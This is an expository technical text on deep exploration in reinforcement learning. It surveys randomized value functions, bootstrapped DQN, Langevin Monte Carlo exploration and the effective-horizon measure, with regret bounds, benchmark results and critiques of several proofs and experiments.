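*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the benefit with an example called deep-sea exploration. In a version with 20 steps, a boat starts in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, the agent presses one of two buttons, which moves the boat down one row and one column left or right. The button for "right" differs from cell to cell. Only an agent that goes right at all 20 steps opens the chest in the bottom right corner, which holds a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal probability. Each step to the right along the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.0005.

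An agent that presses buttons at random opens the chest about once in $2^{20}$ episodes, or once in a million. A purely greedy agent never makes the trip, because the chest is worth nothing on average and the way there carries a penalty of 0.01. Adding random moves to the greedy policy does not help, because the penalty makes that policy go left. An optimistic agent assumes there is a treasure and goes right wherever it knows the button. In each episode it learns the button for at least one more cell on the diagonal, so it opens the chest within 20 episodes.

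A randomised agent draws "treasure" or "bomb" before each episode and behaves like the optimistic agent half the time, so it needs at most about 40 episodes on average. Even if it drew "treasure" only 1% of the time, it would need about 2,000. But it has to keep each draw for the whole episode, because if it drew again at every step, it would have to draw "treasure" 20 times in a row, which again happens about once in a million episodes.

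### Randomised least-squares value iteration

Drawing from the exact Bayesian distribution over value functions takes far too much computation in most problems. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) proposed for linear value functions, obtains a similar draw from ordinary regression on deliberately corrupted data. Before each episode the agent works backwards from the last step, as LSVI-UCB does. Instead of adding a bonus, it adds independent normal noise $z_\tau$ with variance $v$ to every stored reward:

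$$\tilde w_h=\arg\min_{w}\;\sum_\tau\bigl(r_\tau+z_\tau+\tilde V_{h+1}(s'_\tau)-\langle\phi_\tau,w\rangle\bigr)^2+\lVert w-w^0\rVert^2 .$$

The vector $w^0$ is also random, with variance $v$ in every coordinate. In a linear regression with normal noise, the solution is an exact draw from the Bayesian posterior. The predicted value of an action with features $\phi$ then has standard deviation

$$\sqrt v\,\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}\,,$$

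which is LSVI-UCB's bonus with $\sqrt v$ in place of $\beta$. The untried action that received a bonus of $0.40\beta$ in the earlier example now receives a random error with standard deviation $0.40\sqrt v$. The noise also travels backwards. A high draw for a poorly known action at step 15 raises the regression targets at step 14, then at step 13, and so on, until the first step towards it looks attractive.

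Because many draws are too low, the proof cannot rely on optimism in every episode. Osband and colleagues show for tables that the draws are optimistic on average, which is enough to bound the expected regret by the errors along the agent's own path. If the MDP comes from a suitable prior distribution, with $S$ states at each step, the regret is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{SAK}$$

up to logarithms. The theorem sets $v=3H^2$, so with 20 steps the agent adds noise with a standard deviation of 35 to rewards of 0 or 1. This bound is an average over the prior and may not hold for an individual MDP. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) proved a polynomial bound for every tabular MDP, and *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2020) tightened it.

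*Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2019) proves a regret bound of order $d^2H^2\sqrt T$ in linear MDPs for a variant of the algorithm that starts from optimistic values. This is worse than LSVI-UCB's bound by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$. With ten features and 20 steps per episode, and ignoring constants, the bound guarantees an average shortfall of at most one point after 32 billion episodes, compared with 160 million for LSVI-UCB.

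### Bootstrapped DQN

Before every episode, RLSVI refits its value function to all past data with fresh noise, which is too slow for a large network. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) instead train several value functions in parallel and pick one at random for each episode. Their network has shared convolutional layers and ten output "heads", each of which estimates all action values. Each head learns from its own earlier predictions, so its errors stay consistent from one step to the next. In principle, each head also trains on its own random sample of the data, as in the statistical bootstrap.

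They tested the method on chains of states with a tiny reward near the start and a large one at the far end. Methods that explore one step at a time need at least $99+2^{N-11}$ episodes on average to meet the test's success criterion on a chain of $N$ states, or about 550 billion for 50 states. Bootstrapped DQN's learning time grew slowly with the length of the chain. Two variants with the same network failed. One chose a new head at every step, and the deep-sea example predicts its failure. The other followed the majority vote of the heads.

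On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, with less than 20% more computing time. Its peak scores were roughly similar to DQN's. Many Atari games reward small steps in the right direction, so random moves already work fairly well. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from that success, while DQN received no reward in 200 million frames.

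The Atari version also dropped the bootstrap, because giving every head all the data worked as well as giving each a different sample and saved computation. The heads then differed only because they started from different random weights and learned from different predictions. This version had none of RLSVI's added noise, whose variance is set in the theorem.

### Keeping the heads apart

Random starting weights may not keep the heads different for long enough. If every reward so far has been zero, all heads learn to predict zero, and they may agree even about states the agent has never visited. In 2018 Osband and co-authors therefore added a fixed random network, called a prior, to each head. The trainable part learns to cancel the prior on the data, but training does not require it to do so elsewhere.

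DP-DQN, the algorithm in Vashishtha's *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026), needs only one network. For each new draw, it gives the real transitions random weights, mixes in imagined ones from a prior distribution, and trains the network on the result. The share of imagined data shrinks as real data accumulate. On deep-sea problems with $N$ steps, for $N$ up to 50, the number of episodes needed to learn grew roughly as $N^{1.45}$. Going from 20 to 50 steps therefore multiplies the learning time by about 4, whereas with random exploration it would multiply by about a billion. However, the designer has to choose the imagined data, and all the benchmarks are small. In Vashishtha's tests, Bayesian linear regression on a network's last layer, the closest neural analogue of the linear theory, did not solve the deep-sea problem.

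Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, identify three reasons why such methods are unreliable:

- Random ReLU networks make poor priors. They are close to linear over the range of the data, so the uncertainty between two clusters of observations collapses. Random cosine functions with an adjustable length scale preserve it.
- The prior leaks into the rewards. If the prior is −1 in one state and 2 in the next, and the discount factor is 0.99, the trainable network learns from a reward of 2.98 where the true reward is zero.
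- The network gradually loses its ability to learn, because the target keeps moving as the agent explores. Periodically shifting some of the weights towards new random values restores this ability.

Their algorithm, DEVOTE, learns rewards and uncertainty with separate networks. It reached more new states and higher returns than strong baselines in reward-free exploration and continuous control. Exploration worked better when the algorithm passed on the absolute size of the errors rather than their signed values, so DEVOTE replaces random draws with a bonus averaged over its priors. The most successful version is thus closer to optimism than to Thompson sampling.

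### Langevin exploration

Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, put the noise into the training of the weights instead of the data. Their algorithm uses Langevin Monte Carlo, which is gradient descent with a random push at every step:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L(w)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;\varepsilon .$$

Here $L$ is the regression loss, $\eta$ the step size and $\varepsilon$ a vector of standard normal noise. The inverse temperature $\beta$ (unrelated to LSVI-UCB's bonus coefficient) controls the strength of the noise. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of the weights converges to one proportional to $e^{-\beta L(w)}$, which favours weights that fit the data. This method needs no covariance matrix, whereas LSVI-UCB would have to recompute its matrix every time a network's features changed.

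For linear MDPs the regret bound is of order $d^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt T$, the same as for LSVI-UCB and better than Zanette and colleagues' bound. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends such guarantees to an algorithm that trains a separate policy and adds Langevin noise to its value estimates.

The deep version, Adam LMCDQN, replaces plain gradient descent with a variant of Adam, the usual optimiser for neural networks. On chains of 25 to 100 states, in 20 runs of 100,000 steps per method, its performance stayed high as the chains grew, while that of bootstrapped DQN dropped quickly. A run on the longest chain lasted about 900 episodes, fewer than half as many as in the original bootstrapped DQN tests.

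Ishfaq and colleagues then trained it on eight Atari games that are hard to explore, with five runs per game of 50 million frames each. It was competitive with seven baselines overall and clearly ahead in Gravitar and Venture. They took the scores of five baselines from an existing collection but tuned their own algorithm's settings, which may have helped it a little.

The Atari runs were far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The middle column below uses the two-feature example from LSVI-UCB with 20 steps and a million episodes, and omits constants and logarithms from $\beta$.

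| | Theorem | Atari runs |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | linear in fixed features | convolutional network |
| Data per gradient step | everything so far | 32 stored transitions |
| Gradient steps per update | about 940 | 1 |
| Inverse temperature $\beta$ | about 0.001 | $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ |

Averaging the loss over a million stored transitions instead of summing it would account for a factor of a million in $\beta$, which leaves a gap of at least nine orders of magnitude. With the learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and the strongest noise tested, each random push changes a weight by about $10^{-8}$, and the pushes add up to less than 0.0001 over 12.5 million updates. The Adam term can move a weight by up to about $10^{-5}$ in a single update. In Qbert, changing $\beta$ had little effect, while changing the strength of the Adam term had a large one. Qbert gives frequent rewards, so it is a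 weak test of exploration, but these results suggest that the Langevin noise contributed little to the Atari scores.

### Where the proof needs linearity

The regret proof has to show that a drawn value function is optimistic often enough. With linear values, the loss is quadratic and its gradient is linear in the weights, so if the weights are normally distributed before an update, they still are afterwards. Ishfaq and colleagues can therefore write down their mean and covariance exactly. For an action with features $\phi$, the regression error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, and the random spread of the draw is at least as large as this bound if $\beta$ is small enough. A draw is then optimistic about the action with probability at least 12%.

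This step fails for a neural network. The loss is no longer quadratic, so the weights have no known distribution after a finite number of steps. There is also no fixed matrix $\Lambda$ that bounds the error in states the agent has not visited, and nothing ensures that the spread is large where the error is large. A perfect sampler would not be enough, because the proof also uses the linear MDP assumption to ensure that the backup of every estimate is linear.

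With a single draw, the theorem holds with a probability of at most 88%. To raise this, Ishfaq and colleagues keep several sets of weights and use the highest prediction. Their formula gives about 150 sets for 20 steps, a million episodes and 95% confidence. But the printed proof has a gap, because they derive the 12% probability that a draw is optimistic for one state and action at a time, then apply it to all of them at once. In a table the random errors are independent, so the probability that one draw is optimistic about ten entries together could be as low as $0.12^{10}$, less than one in a billion. A repair would probably need more sets as $d$ grows.

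### The effective horizon

PPO and DQN explore mostly by random moves, yet they solve many tasks for which the worst-case theory predicts exponential learning times. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested which bounds predict when these algorithms succeed. They built complete tables for 155 deterministic MDPs with episodes of 10 to 200 steps: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (a set of procedurally generated games) and 33 small gridworlds. From these tables, they calculated each bound exactly and compared it with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed to find an optimal policy.

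In 104 of the 155 MDPs, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action that would be best if all later moves were random. PPO solved 77% of these within five million steps but only 29% of the others. The effective horizon turns this observation into a measure of difficulty. Consider an algorithm that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, follows each with $m$ random playouts, keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With $A$ actions, its effective horizon is

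$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min_k\,\bigl(k+\log_A m_k\bigr),$$

where $m_k$ is the number of playouts it needs to find an optimal policy at least half the time. It then uses $H^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ steps in total. If three actions, one step of lookahead and 27 playouts are enough, the effective horizon is 4.

When only one sequence of actions earns a reward, as in the deep sea, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. When every correct action earns a reward, it is close to 1, even if the agent receives all the rewards at the end. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. The worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

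For the MDPs that the algorithm solved, the table gives the rank correlation between each bound and the measured number of steps (1 means the same order) and the factor by which the bound was typically off.

| Bound | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical factor, PPO | Typical factor, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^10 |
| Time for random moves to visit everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^6 |
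| Exploration bonuses | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 1 × 10^5 | 8 × 10^4 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

For each algorithm, the effective horizon ranked the tasks about as well as the other algorithm's results did (0.77). The bound for exploration bonuses was closer in size but ranked the tasks poorly, which is unsurprising because PPO and DQN don't use such bonuses. The effective horizon also predicted whether PPO or DQN would succeed in 86% of cases. DQN succeeded in 75% of the MDPs, so always predicting success for DQN would have been right nearly as often.

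The evidence on reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the optimal policy, is mixed. On 77 modified gridworlds, the effective horizon predicted the change in PPO's learning time better than the planning window did (correlation of 0.48 against 0.20), but it predicted the change in DQN's learning time less well (0.35 against 0.70).

*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the link with random play. It studies policies that favour actions that tended to precede good outcomes in past behaviour, and suggests that deep reinforcement learning approximates such policies. They go wrong when the best action depends on later play being better than it was in the past data. In 140 random MDPs with 4 to 122 states, a measure of this mismatch correlated positively with the estimated effective horizon.

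Calculating the effective horizon requires the full table, so it can't be used to predict results in large new environments. For full-length Atari games, Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare learning curves. Their simple playout algorithm beat both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and at least one of them in three more. They left random transitions and continuous actions to later work. In a deterministic MDP, a fixed list of actions is enough to solve the task, so the measure does not account for generalisation between states, which is the reason for using a network.
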